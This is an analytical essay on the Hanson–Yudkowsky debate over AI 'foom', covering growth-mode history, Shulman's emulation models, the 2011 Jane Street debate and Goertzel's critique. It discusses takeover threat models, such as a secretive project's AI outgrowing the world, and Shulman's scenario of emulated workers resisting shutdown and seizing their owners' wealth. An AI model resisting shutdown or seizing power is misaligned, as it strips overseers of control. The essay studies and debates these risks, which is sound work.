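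The argument still does not reach the Institute's practical conclusion, because great care might consist of testing and going slowly. It needs three more lines:

7. Great care requires a theory of Friendliness, because testing and caution are not enough.
8. Once the first AGI is running, nobody will have time to finish the theory and apply it before the AGI takes control.
9. So humanity will survive the first AGI only if the theory is ready before anyone builds it.

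The conclusion now follows. Line 8 is easy to defend if the takeoff lasts a week and much harder if it lasts two years. Line 7 needs its own defence however fast or local the takeoff is. Hanson wrote, evidently in reply to a reader of Overcoming Bias, that if Yudkowsky was right about very rapid local growth, the next issue would be why developers would so badly misjudge their control of it. A donor deciding whether to pay for the theory would also have to believe that people can produce it in time and that whoever builds the first AGI will use it.

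## What earlier growth transitions say about first movers

Line 3 of the repaired argument predicts what will happen when somebody first finds a much faster way to grow. Hanson thought this had happened several times already, and that the first movers had gained less each time. He made the case in *Outside View of Singularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias from June 2008, five months before the main debate. He borrowed Kahneman and Lovallo's distinction between an "inside view" of a project, which works through its plan and likely obstacles, and an "outside view", which looks at how similar projects turned out. Hanson thought almost everybody who wrote about the singularity took the inside view and forgot how quickly errors accumulate when reasoning about details.

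### A series of growth modes

An outside view needs a class of similar events. Hanson chose the rare occasions when growth switched from one roughly steady rate to a much faster one, and he calls each period of steady growth a growth mode. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that a few exponential curves added together fit estimates of world output over two million years. A simplified version, with *t* in years, is

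output = *A* · 2<sup>*t*/250,000</sup> + *B* · 2<sup>*t*/900</sup> + *C* · 2<sup>*t*/15</sup>.

The three terms are hunting, farming and industry. A new mode can arrive with little warning because it starts out too small to notice but doubles so much faster than the old one that it soon accounts for most of the total.

The doubling times come from Hanson's popular article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*. During the hunting era, the population grew from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people, nearly nine doublings in two million years. Hanson is more tentative about the earlier era of growth in animal brain size.

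| Transition | Years ago | Doubling time afterwards | How the innovation spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million | roughly 37 million years (16 doublings before humans) | By descent |
| Humans | 2 million | 250,000 years | By descent: humans displaced their rivals |
| Farming | 10,000 | 900 years | Farmers spread, and their neighbours copied them |
| Industry | 200 | 15 years | Mostly by copying and trade, first within Western Europe |

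Farming sped growth up about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold. If the next transition is similar, Hanson wrote, the world economy will soon double every week to month. His own figures give a slightly slower range, since dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. The difference doesn't affect his dispute with Yudkowsky.

Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would arrive by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. It doubled about nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so a new mode may be overdue. If the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, as the era of brain growth did, the next mode should arrive by around 2075. The abstract of the 2000 paper says only that the pattern "weakly" suggests a new mode within a century. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that only a fool would confidently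 expect all the patterns to continue, though he thought it also foolish to ignore them.

The growth series doesn't show who owns the growth. In the formula, *C* begins as the output of a few people in one place. The curve would look the same whether those people's descendants ended up with everything or the whole world copied them. Hanson therefore needed separate evidence about first movers.

### Who gained from each transition

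The first humans gained nearly everything. In a comment that he and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson explained that useful genes rarely cross between species. Once protohumans stumbled on the key brain improvements, chimpanzees could not acquire them, and the improvements could spread only as humans did. He saw the origin of life as an even more extreme case, because our form of life seems to have left no trace of any other.

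Farming could spread in two ways. Farmers had more surviving children and took over new land, and hunters who lived near them could learn to farm. Hanson thought each accounted for about half of the spread. The early farmers' descendants therefore ended up with a far larger share of the world than they began with, but so did the descendants of many hunters who learned to farm from their neighbors.

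Copying mattered more in the industrial revolution. Britain started it and for a time dominated much of the world, but Hanson thought Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, which traded with it and copied its methods. Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders.

Hanson suggested three reasons for the decline. One is that each doubling of the economy spanned fewer generations. With 25-year generations, a doubling took about 10,000 generations under hunting, 36 under farming and less than one under industry. If the leaders' head start lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time, successful families had fewer and fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else. This trend could reverse for machines. If copying a digital worker takes an hour and the economy doubles every week, each doubling contains 168 generations, more than under farming. Hanson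 acknowledged that the argument was sensitive to generation times, and he regarded the other two reasons as more robust.

Hanson's other reasons were that information now spreads more easily and that people depend on one another over ever larger areas. Both reappeared in "Friendliness Factors" that November. He concluded that the next transition would bring a moderate amount of inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

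Britain's case is less reassuring than Hanson made it sound. He treats Western Europe as the real unit of the industrial revolution, and Western Europe did gain a good deal by moving first. An AI project is in Britain's position if it relies on other firms for chips, data and customers, but it is more like Western Europe if it can supply its own needs.

### An economy of emulations

Hanson expected the next growth mode to come from whole-brain emulations. He reasoned that no improvement to a single sector could speed up the whole economy enough to start one. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which he put at less than a tenth of American output. Human labor accounts for much more, since wages make up about two thirds of all income in rich countries.

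An emulation could do most jobs about as well as the person it came from, so a modest fall in its price would open a huge range of work to machines all at once. Growth would then accelerate, even without machines more intelligent than people, because firms could make workers much faster than parents can raise and educate them. The cost of those workers would also fall as quickly as the cost of computing, which has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. A larger computer industry would improve computers even faster.

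Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" (22 November 2008), in which the leading project gets rich without taking over the world, also describes how the gains would spread. He thought dozens of groups would try to build an emulation once they could get a 1% chance of success for less than a billion dollars. The winners would cut the cost of running an emulation by several orders of magnitude, mostly through many small improvements. Success would also depend on suppliers, distributors and regulators, so the team that was best at emulating a brain might not sell the most emulated workers. Emulations would then design better chips and emulations for a whole economy of owners and customers.

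James Miller, the other guest contributor, gave a reason to expect plenty of warning. A group with $300 million could rent idle machines for a thousand hours instead of buying a computer, which would let it use perhaps $3 billion worth of hardware to show that an emulation works. Emulations would therefore exist for years before they were cheap enough to transform the economy, and everybody would know what was coming. Miller did not find this comforting, because he expected governments to spend trillions on crash programmes and take large risks to win. The United States and China, for example, might each do this even though both would prefer to go slowly.

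Hanson objected that Miller and Shulman assumed everyone would behave as if in a total war. He said emulations would displace competitors by costing less, as most new technologies do, whereas nuclear weapons are useful only for war. In IEEE Spectrum he had argued that tall and short people don't go to war with each other because they trade, make friends and marry. Robots as well integrated into the economy, he thought, would be unlikely to exterminate anyone. People might no longer be able to live on their wages, but those who owned land or shares would get rich very quickly.

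### Shulman's concentrated version

Shulman accepted emulations as a starting point and argued that they could still produce a local takeoff. His idea of staffing a project with copies of a few loyal people was one part of this. Another was a small mathematical model, which he published on the same day as Hanson's post. Let *s* be the amount of research already done on emulation, measured in researcher-years, *h* the hardware a project has, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

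d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*).

More research makes emulations more efficient, so the same hardware runs more researchers, who do more research. Shulman pointed out that research doubles at regular intervals only if efficiency (*e*) is proportional to accumulated research (*s*). In that case, ten times as much hardware makes each interval a tenth as long, so a doubling time of a year falls to about five weeks. If *e* rises more steeply, growth accelerates until something stops it.

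If returns to research diminish, so that *e* grows only as the square root of *s*, efficiency increases by the same amount each year and takes longer and longer to double. Extra hardware then gives the project a much larger workforce but does not produce an explosion. Shulman's claim that a tenfold increase in hardware would bring an "immediate explosion of improvement" is true only if returns to research do not diminish too quickly.

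But he had good reason to expect a sudden increase in hardware. Once emulations became cheaper than engineers, a project that had employed a few thousand people of mixed ability could run as many copies of its best engineers as it had computers for. A government could increase the project's staff to millions by giving it a large share of the nation's server farms. A secretive firm could keep its emulations in the building and raise money by selling the music and computer games they wrote online.

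Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". A firm that uses an emulated engineer for its own research gives up the money it could earn by renting that engineer out, so the engineer is not really cheap. Other firms with money can invest in research too. Miller added that a lagging firm with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that only the leader can turn money into emulated researchers at that price, and that selling the technology would mean losing control of it.

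Whether the leader keeps its advantage depends largely on whether it rents its emulated engineers to competitors. If it does, competitors can use them to improve their own emulations, and Hanson's objection succeeds. If it refuses, money does not help competitors much, at least until they work out the design themselves. Shulman's model contains only one project, so it shows how fast the leader might advance but not how long it would stay ahead.

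In his second post, on 23 November, Shulman gave another argument against the peaceful picture. In his example, a million copies of a programmer called Alice all specialize in one programming language. A new language replaces it, copies of Bob learn the new one, and the Alices can no longer pay the rent on their hardware, so their owners switch them off. Shulman asked whether a million closely related minds would accept this when most other emulations expected the same fate. If they resisted, they might seize their owners' wealth. If their owners could make them obedient enough to accept being switched off, a government could also use obedient emulations to take over the world.

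The second half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a worker who obeys an eviction law may still refuse to help one owner conquer all the others. But it does weaken Hanson's claim that history favours a broad sharing of gains, because farmers and factory owners could not copy their most loyal workers a million times.

### "The Weak Inside View"

Yudkowsky's main reply was the post "The Weak Inside View", published on 18 November 2008. He agreed that the outside view works well when a new case resembles many old ones, as when people estimate how long an ordinary project will take. He also thought people could calculate a result nobody has seen before if the system's parts are individually predictable, as in a moon rocket. He thought the arrival of AI was a third sort of problem, in which the underlying causes change. In such cases, people can only think about the causes and draw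 rough conclusions where the evidence strongly favours one side.

His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. That trend was produced by human engineers, whose neurons all ran at the same speed. He saw no reason to expect the same doubling time if minds running a million times faster replaced them. He predicted only that progress should speed up. He also noted that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen without any comparable change in their causes.

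This is a good argument against Hanson's forecast of a week to a month. It is much weaker against his claim about first movers, because faster minds could work for many competing firms. To undermine that claim, Yudkowsky also had to show that AI would change the causes of sharing. He came closer a few days later, in the comments under "Surprised by Brains", where he argued that the important improvements would be to the design of the mind itself. A person cannot install a better cortical algorithm the way a hunter could take up farming.

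Yudkowsky ended his post by asking Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of exponentials simply failed to continue. Hanson said he gave that a probability of about a quarter to a half, so it would be "only one or two bits of surprise". (An event with probability one half carries one bit of surprise, and an event with probability one quarter carries two.)

Hanson openly conceded that the growth series might break, but this conceded little about local takeoff. The series could also break if growth stayed slow or became extremely fast for everyone. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance to a sudden, overwhelmingly powerful AI, which would certainly break the series. His figures imply that even if he had learned the series would break, he would have put the chance of such an AI at no more than about 2 to 4%.

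### How much a few cases can show

In a 2013 blog post, *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the statistician Olle Häggström calls the growth series "not terribly convincing". He thought there were too few data and too little explanation of why the regularity should continue. The claim about first movers rests on even fewer cases, since Hanson compares their gains in detail only for humans, farming and industry. If the order were random, three gains would still run from largest to smallest one time in six. The support for the claim comes from good reasons to think that copying and trade limit a leader's gains, and these reasons do not depend on the gains having shrunk from one transition to the next.

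Later researchers have also questioned whether there were separate growth modes. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) found that the world economy has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown larger. If growth speeds up with size in this way, there may be no distinct transitions whose first movers can be compared. The evidence may be too poor to settle the question. In a comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built such a model wrote that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal argument.

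Yudkowsky objected to the choice of cases more than to their number. He thought that calling brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" very nearly assumed Hanson's conclusion. Farming had not occurred to him when he listed the major innovations. It multiplied the number of people, but he was interested in how well a process finds good designs, and population size can be a poor measure of that. For example, a new kind of wolf might be 20% better at hunting but use 10% more energy. It would replace the old wolves, but there would be fewer wolves because the supply of prey is fixed.

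Hanson replied that everyone has to understand new things with concepts learned from old ones. His came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own. Hanson had also tried to check Yudkowsky's concepts against history. In June he took Yudkowsky to be claiming that the largest accelerations came from changes to the process of improvement itself, such as sex in biology, or writing and science in human history. Hanson found that this did not fit the record, because writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little to improve crops. Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into his account, and that such changes were too rare to explain most of history. That may be right, but it left Yudkowsky's theory with few historical successes to compare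 with those of Hanson's.

### Choosing the comparison

Yudkowsky thought the only event comparable in size to self-improving AI was the origin of life. The first replicator had nothing to share improvements with, because nothing else in the world was searching for better designs. The origin of life is a weak precedent for first movers in AI, mainly because a new AI would appear in a world full of people, companies and probably other AIs, all trying to improve their own designs.

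The origin of humans is a closer match, and Yudkowsky also used human brains as evidence that gains can come suddenly. Chimpanzees were capable animals, but they could not copy the first humans living alongside them. People might likewise be unable to copy AI. But Hanson asked why other AIs would also be unable to, which the comparison with chimpanzees does not explain. Two AI projects may use similar computers and hire from the same universities, so an insight might pass between them as easily as a farming technique passed between villages. The motion the two men debated in 2011 drew on the same comparison with past transitions.

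Software is easier to keep secret than farming, which favours the leader. As a commenter pointed out under *Outside View of Singularity*, a rival can look at a field or a steam engine and work out how to copy it, but a company can keep its code on its own server and sell only the results. Shulman made a similar point about secrecy using the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union obtained the project's secrets because several of the scientists sympathised with communism. The project kept its secrets much better from the Nazis, with whom few of the scientists sympathised.

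## The 2011 live debate: whether AI projects share what they learn

On 29 June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated for about ninety minutes before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The transcript in their book opens with both trying to remember the motion. They settled on the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion will soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry did. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. Writing about the debate four days later, Hanson gave the wording as "much larger".

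The motion is a weaker claim than local fast takeoff. Hanson estimated that the first farmers and their descendants accounted for about half of the spread of farming. A company that owned two thirds of the world ten years after building the first AI would exceed that share, even though its AI had not outgrown everyone in a week and its rivals still held the other third. A listener who expected this could vote with Yudkowsky and still reject local fast takeoff.

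Most of the debate was about the stronger claim. Hanson granted at the start that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should work on the problem, and said he disputed only the probability. Both men expected machines to do most of the world's thinking eventually, and Hanson thought the economy might then grow much faster. He worried that people would neglect other disruptive possibilities because the one Yudkowsky described "looks so sexy".

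### Film villains and species

Yudkowsky began with his "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team's AI becomes able to reprogram itself. Hanson compared the team to a James Bond villain, who has an island, minions and devices that nobody else has invented. Captain Nemo, in the film of *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*, is an even purer case, since he and a few helpers invent submarines, undersea cities and nuclear weapons. Hanson thought this made wonderful fiction, but he said that real inventors who cut themselves off have to compete with everybody who didn't, and that it has been very rare for any one place to get far enough ahead to do anything like take over the world.

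Yudkowsky replied that his examples were not all fictional, because one species had in fact beaten all the others. He thought the AI projects of 2011 looked much more like species than like trading countries. Members of a species share genes with one another, but each species evolves separately. Similarly, an AI project might import a published library, but it wrote most of its own code and used very little of what other projects' programs had learned. A country that stopped trading would become much poorer, but Yudkowsky saw no comparable loss for an AI project that used published work and developed the rest itself.

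Hanson answered that humans had won so completely because other species could not share their advantage, whereas AI projects could. For example, a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, because more people help to improve it. Yudkowsky said he suspected that their hosts used a proprietary language, and somebody in the audience corrected him, saying it was esoteric but not proprietary. Hanson said the hosts had made a trade-off, since a specialised language suits its owner better but has fewer people working on it. A team alone in a basement makes an extreme version of the same trade-off, and it needs some other huge advantage to make up for the lack of outside help.

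Hanson did not really dispute Yudkowsky's description of the field, but he thought it described a stage that would pass. Researchers who build demonstrations can ignore compatibility, just as the first people to build cars did not have to match them to existing roads or filling stations. Once a car industry exists, manufacturers, suppliers and repair shops depend on shared standards, and a manufacturer that ignores them loses business. Hanson expected the same pressure in an economy of smart machines, while Yudkowsky expected the first AI that really worked to be a one-of-a-kind prototype from a research project. They therefore disagreed partly about which would come first, an ordinary AI industry or a prototype that could improve itself. Hanson's comparison is better in the first case and Yudkowsky's in the second.

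### Whether AIs could trade at all

Yudkowsky had set out the technical side of his case in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", his post of 3 December 2008. He pointed out that a chess programmer can get a database of past games, but nobody sells what another program has learned from those games in a form a new program can use. He then imagined two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, even if both run the same source code. If their designs also differ, somebody has to do immense work before they can exchange plain facts about the world, let alone skills. Cheap computing also makes it easier for each AI to take the raw data and learn everything again.

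Yudkowsky thought that improvements to an AI's own code would be just as hard to share, because an AI can change its own program much more easily than it can adapt the change for a program built differently. Abstract insights would be easier to share, but an AI that can understand an abstract insight about minds and work out how to apply it to its own design can already do AI theory. He expected the takeoff to begin at about that point, so trade between AIs would start too late to keep them at similar levels of ability.

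Hanson's trading economy also needs specialists, and Yudkowsky doubted they would exist. He thought a person's skill at biological research, for example, comes from many parts of the brain working together, and that the same parts could do many other jobs. He compared an AI with humanlike ability in only one field to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

Even if two AIs cannot exchange improvements, the people who build them can read the same papers, hire each other's staff and rewrite a rival's idea to suit their own system. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he said the basement team would use published insights. His argument works best for the period after an AI has become better than its makers at improving itself, when human engineers can no longer carry the important ideas from one project to another.

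Hanson replied three days later in "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that almost every technology begins in a wide variety of styles and then converges, which is why steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail now look so odd. As standards settle, competitors make smaller variations on the accepted approach, and those who keep to strange designs are marginalized. He argued that the projects Yudkowsky had seen at AGI conferences were incompatible because visionaries' projects always are, and that commercial programmers try much harder to match standards and share sources.

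Hanson also thought sharing would be unavoidable because an AI needs so much content. He used "content" to mean everything in a mind that helps it direct its attention well, not only facts such as the capital of France. He argued that nobody could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. In his view, the whole point of Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long-running project to give a computer a large stock of common-sense knowledge, was that AI researchers neglect compatibility and sharing. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data or data that its parents have already processed. Hanson said babies get raw data, but they are also born with expectations about which patterns to look for, and adults then direct their attention and tell them a great deal. He thought an AI would likewise have to inherit much of what humanity already knows.

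This last point supports Hanson's case less than he needed. An AI can inherit human knowledge from books and websites, and Yudkowsky said in 2011 that he expected it to do so by absorbing what it wanted from the internet. But an AI could learn from humanity this way without giving anything back or sharing what it learns afterwards with rival projects.

### Secrets and leaks

Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that he saw people either publish their research or keep it to themselves. He knew of no industry where a few leading firms, such as three top trading firms, share all their innovations with one another and no one else, and he invited the audience to correct him. Hanson replied with the example of Silicon Valley. A software company that moves there knows its employees will leave and take secrets with them, but it accepts this because it will learn other companies' secrets the same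 way.

Yudkowsky regarded this as a lesser form of publication, since no company hands over an innovation in return for another. He asked whether any industry punishes a member that uses the others' ideas and publishes none of its own. If none does, a project can take without giving. He said that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everybody else would release theirs. (He added that there would be no windows in the basement.)

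Suppose that 100 projects each produce 1% of the field's progress and all publish. One of them stops publishing but continues to read. It loses nothing, and its rivals lose only 1% of the progress they used. If it then becomes 50% more productive, it advances just 0.5% faster, because 99% of the progress it uses still comes from outside. Yudkowsky had given the same figures in 2008 to explain why Engelbart's team could not have pulled ahead of the world. To double its speed, the secretive project would have to become 101 times as productive. A project that already produced half of the progress it used would only have to become three times as productive.

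Wide sharing therefore defends well against a rival with a modest secret but poorly against one with an enormous secret. Yudkowsky accepted the first point in his closing statement. He said that if intelligence consists of many small pieces developed in many places, any one project does only a small fraction of the total work, and nothing like a nuclear chain reaction can start inside it. But he did not think intelligence was divided so finely.

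Hanson thought that leaks would be common whatever firms intended. Yudkowsky said that a firm could keep its secrets if it was willing to spend a bit more money. When Hanson asked why firms didn't do so, Yudkowsky answered that the National Security Agency does. That example shows that secrecy is possible for a very large agency, but it is little evidence about a small team that depends on hiring researchers from other projects. Hanson allowed that secrecy makes sense in the middle of a total war, for a technology with strong military uses and few others. Otherwise, he thought, a country usually gains more by adding its technology to the common pool. Yudkowsky said this was plausible in the same way as the claim that wars should never happen because both sides would always do better by not fighting.

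Yudkowsky and Hanson both agreed with a man in the audience that if an AI goes from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability in less time, and everything else keeps its pace, the gains are more likely to stay local. The man also suggested that a single key idea is easier to leak than a vast database whose parts all link together. This is awkward for both speakers, because the great insight that Yudkowsky's scenario depends on could leak in one conversation, while the detailed content that Hanson considered more important would be hard to take. Hanson replied that if two teams each have thirty insights that the other lacks, neither has much of an overall lead and the insights keep spreading. When only one thing matters, he said, one team is more likely to have it alone for a while.

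### Doing without the rest of the world

A project that keeps its ideas secret may still have to buy chips and electricity, and its suppliers then limit how fast it can go. Both men had written about this on 27 November 2008. Hanson's post, "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky is economic self-sufficiency), consists mostly of extracts from an essay he wrote in 1999. He argued that futurists habitually imagine things as more independent than they turn out to be. They expect self-sufficient colonies in space, although hardly anyone wants to build one in Antarctica, which would be easier. They also expect factories that make everything they need on the spot. Hanson suspected that people picture the future this way because their ancestors lived in small tribes that supplied most of their own needs.

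He included the local singularity in his list and identified two assumptions behind it. The first is that progress in some field depends only on advances within that field, which a small group can keep producing at will. The second is that progress in that field alone is enough to let the group take over the world. He agreed that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but argued that small groups that trade are too, and that they remain far ahead of the isolated ones.

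Yudkowsky's post, "Total Nano Domination", accepts much of this about the past. Computers help people design better computers, yet no firm or country has ever compounded a lead in computing into world domination. Anyone who writes better software still needs Intel for chips and a power company for electricity, and cannot improve either from inside a software firm. Yudkowsky guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have used a modern computer sent back to 1950 to take over the world, because it would have had no factories to make more.

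He thought that molecular nanotechnology might be different, because a machine that builds things from atoms could make its own parts and solar cells. But he did not claim that the first country to have it would win. Factories might make 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 90%, and a country whose factories reached 100% would have rivals close behind that still had nuclear missiles. The country would also have to design weapons before it could build them. He was willing to believe that countries would approach 100% gradually, without any of them gaining a sudden military advantage.

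He thought the danger would be greater if the researchers ran on computers. In his example, several states already have nanotechnology and are racing to emulate human brains. One succeeds a day before the others, and its emulations run ten thousand times as fast as people. An hour gives them about a year to work, in which they might raise their speed to a hundred thousand times human. The next hour gives them more than ten years. The state could publish its improvements so that everyone kept up, but it would have to trust that no partner was holding back a trick that made its own emulations ten times faster.

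Yudkowsky said he did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought somebody would use such powerful computers to make an Unfriendly AI first. He was illustrating a general claim that races become less stable as competitors bring more of their supply chain and research in-house. Hanson welcomed the post as finally reaching the heart of Yudkowsky's argument. It is also Yudkowsky's best answer to the charge of autarky, since it explains what a project would need to be self-sufficient.

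But in the example the nanotechnology and the computers come first, and the whole world spends years building them. In the comments to his own post, Hanson made the related point that a highly automated factory need not make everything itself, because different groups can automate different stages of production and send each other the parts. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does most of its own calculations on general-purpose chips instead of sending them to distant specialists, although sending information costs almost nothing. He admitted that this proved nothing about factories.

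### The case Hanson conceded

In 2011 Hanson offered a scenario that he said fitted Yudkowsky's concerns much better than the basement scenario did. A brain emulation is useless until it is correct, and then it works as well as the person it came from. Yudkowsky compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting 90% of the digits right does not get you 90% of the person. If computers are already cheap when the first team succeeds, that team can run a great many fast emulations at once.

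The risk depends on which technology is ready last. If scanning is last, Hanson expected a large consortium to form and pay for the final scan. If computers are last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, which he thought was the most likely case. The worrying case is that researchers have the scans and computers before they know how to model brain cells, because nobody can predict when one team will suddenly work it out. Hanson therefore objected to local takeoff because he saw no reason to expect a sharp threshold in hand-coded AI, though he accepted that such thresholds exist in technology.

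He did not think speed alone would help one team if there was no threshold. If every team's emulations run twenty times as fast as people, the whole economy grows faster and nobody gains on anybody else. Yudkowsky brought up an analysis by Shulman, in which the team whose emulations run 10% faster than the rest soon has the entire market. He also mentioned a study, which he thought was by the consulting firm McKinsey, that found that factories' productivity differed by a factor of five and that the worst took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that a 10% advantage would not win the market in real life, "but only because the market is inefficient".

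### The votes

Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. In the second vote, 32 were for and 33 against, so Yudkowsky had lost thirteen votes and Hanson seven. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific and said many more people were now undecided. He had collected the second ballots during questions, before the exchange about the National Security Agency and before either man summed up.

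Hanson wrote that he had "won", in quotation marks, and that this probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such debates. He had "won" an earlier debate against Bryan Caplan in the same sense, although Caplan still finished ahead, 25 votes to 20. At Jane Street, the number of people who took a side fell from 85 to 65, and the final margin was one vote. The result is some evidence that the debate made people less sure of their views, but almost no evidence about who was right.

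### Hanson's statement of July 2011

In "Debating Yudkowsky", his post reporting the votes, Hanson restated the dispute, as he saw it, as a question about how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are, meaning insights into thinking in general rather than into a particular subject. If there are many, and using them requires rebuilding a mind, ordinary people cannot use them, but a team that finds one could build an AI around it. For the basement story to work, this AI must then find further insights faster than all the other teams combined, even though those teams share their results, until after a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world.

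Hanson explicitly excluded the advantages that any AI would have over a brain, such as silicon's speed and a program's ability to rewrite itself, because every competing AI team has them. He had made the same argument at Jane Street. When Yudkowsky picked up his laptop to illustrate the speed of silicon, Hanson replied that plenty of people have such machines in their basements, so the winning machine must be better than the others. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between claiming that no great leap beyond human ability was possible and claiming that many projects would make the leap together. The complaint was fair for that evening's debate, but Hanson clarified his position in the July statement, where he says that superintelligences will exist and rests his case on the comparison with rival machines.

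This also exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's closing argument that the first working AI would have a large advantage over biological brains. That advantage is enough for a local takeoff if the next project is years behind. But if several projects are within weeks of one another, he also has to explain why the second AI would not soon have the same advantage.

Hanson listed six of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting powerful insights and answered each. Most of them concern human brains and how people came to dominate chimpanzees. The sixth is that AGI researchers concentrate on architecture and share little content. Hanson replied that AGI researchers were a small community, and that the great majority of AI researchers collect and apply small insights. He added that universities discourage the large team projects that would bring much content together, because small changes to a big system are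 hard to publish.

He gave five reasons for thinking such insights rare. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and the great transitions of the past seem to have come from better ways of spreading innovations. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures usually rearrange old ones. Lenat had concluded that Eurisko, his earlier self-modifying program, stopped improving because it contained too little knowledge. Recent successes such as Watson, the IBM program that had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, owed more to cheaper hardware and many small contributions combined than to new designs.

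These are reasons to doubt that one insight could produce a hundredfold gain in productivity, but they do not show that AI teams will share what they learn. Hanson assumed sharing when he required the leader to outpace all the others combined. If Yudkowsky was right that projects behave like species, the leader would face many separate rivals, each much easier to outpace than all of them combined.

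### What stayed unresolved

Kaj Sotala wrote a summary of the whole dispute for Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, dated January 2013. He found that the two still disagreed about how far an AI's resources would be local, how much knowledge AIs would share with one another, and whether to think of an intelligence explosion as a winner-take-all contest. The only probabilities he could report were those Hanson had given in November 2008. The question about sharing was the easiest of the three to investigate before any takeoff, because anybody could watch whether AI projects came to use more of one another's work.

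Sotala traced much of the disagreement to the concepts each man trusted. Yudkowsky reasoned from "optimization power", a process's ability to bring about specific results that would be very unlikely to arise by chance, while Hanson preferred economists' models of growth. Yudkowsky had said that evolution searches cumulatively for better designs and that star formation does not. Sotala thought this part of the concept needed a more rigorous explanation, because someone could argue that stars and galaxies also build on what came before.

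In June 2012, Yudkowsky complained about what he called "reference class tennis", in which each person brings a favourite comparison and refuses to look at how the new thing would work. He gave Hanson's comparison of AI to farming and industry as an example. Hanson replied in February 2013 that he had never claimed there was one true analogy, and that he used past transitions as a useful but weak starting point. He agreed that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be a new factor, but argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years and growth had sped up greatly only three times. He added that if people did one day see AIs improving themselves substantially, what they learned might also change how they think about other kinds of growth.

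## How outsiders found the premise: Goertzel and Karnofsky

Hanson came across the premise while arguing with Yudkowsky about how economies grow. Goertzel and Karnofsky found it while trying to understand why the Institute was so worried. Neither could find its reasons in one place, so each tried to write them down. Both came to doubt that AI ability would leap suddenly, but neither made Hanson's objection that the leader's gains would spread to everyone else.

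### Goertzel's four premises

Goertzel (2010) published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* on his blog on 29 October. He wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without seeing a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea, and he asked readers to send him a link if there was one. In the meantime he assembled the argument from four claims that he had often heard from people around the Institute, stressing that he was quoting nobody in particular:

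1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

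Goertzel said that the argument makes sense if one accepts the premises, but the premises as he lists them are too weak for the conclusion. The Scary Idea holds that disaster is highly likely, while his list calls a hard takeoff only "fairly likely". If the chance of a hard takeoff is 60%, the chance of disaster by this route is at most 60%, even if every unproven design that takes off is fatal. A 90% chance of disaster would require, for example, a 95% chance of a hard takeoff and a 95% chance that disaster follows. The claims about random minds and fragile values support only the second of these probabilities, so hard takeoff matters as much to the argument as all the claims about values combined.

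Goertzel found it reasonably plausible that a random mind would be unfriendly, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness that discourages killing other thinking beings. He disagreed more with the rest of the argument. He thought human values were fairly robust, because they have kept changing and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress up to that point to be somewhat gradual.

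If takeoff begins at roughly human ability, Goertzel's gradual period comes before it. He could therefore accept that an AGI might surpass everyone within a week, as long as people had already lived with weaker AGIs for years. He rejected the idea of a takeoff that would catch people unprepared. He did not discuss whether other projects would keep up with the leader.

Goertzel's own plan depended on having those years. Developers would build artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their thinking. They would use the results to develop a theory of how such systems behave. Humanity could then decide, with much better knowledge, whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technology from going wrong. Goertzel understood why believers in the Scary Idea would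 object that one of the artificial toddlers might take off. He gave them little reason to think it wouldn't, beyond his own judgment of how AGI would develop.

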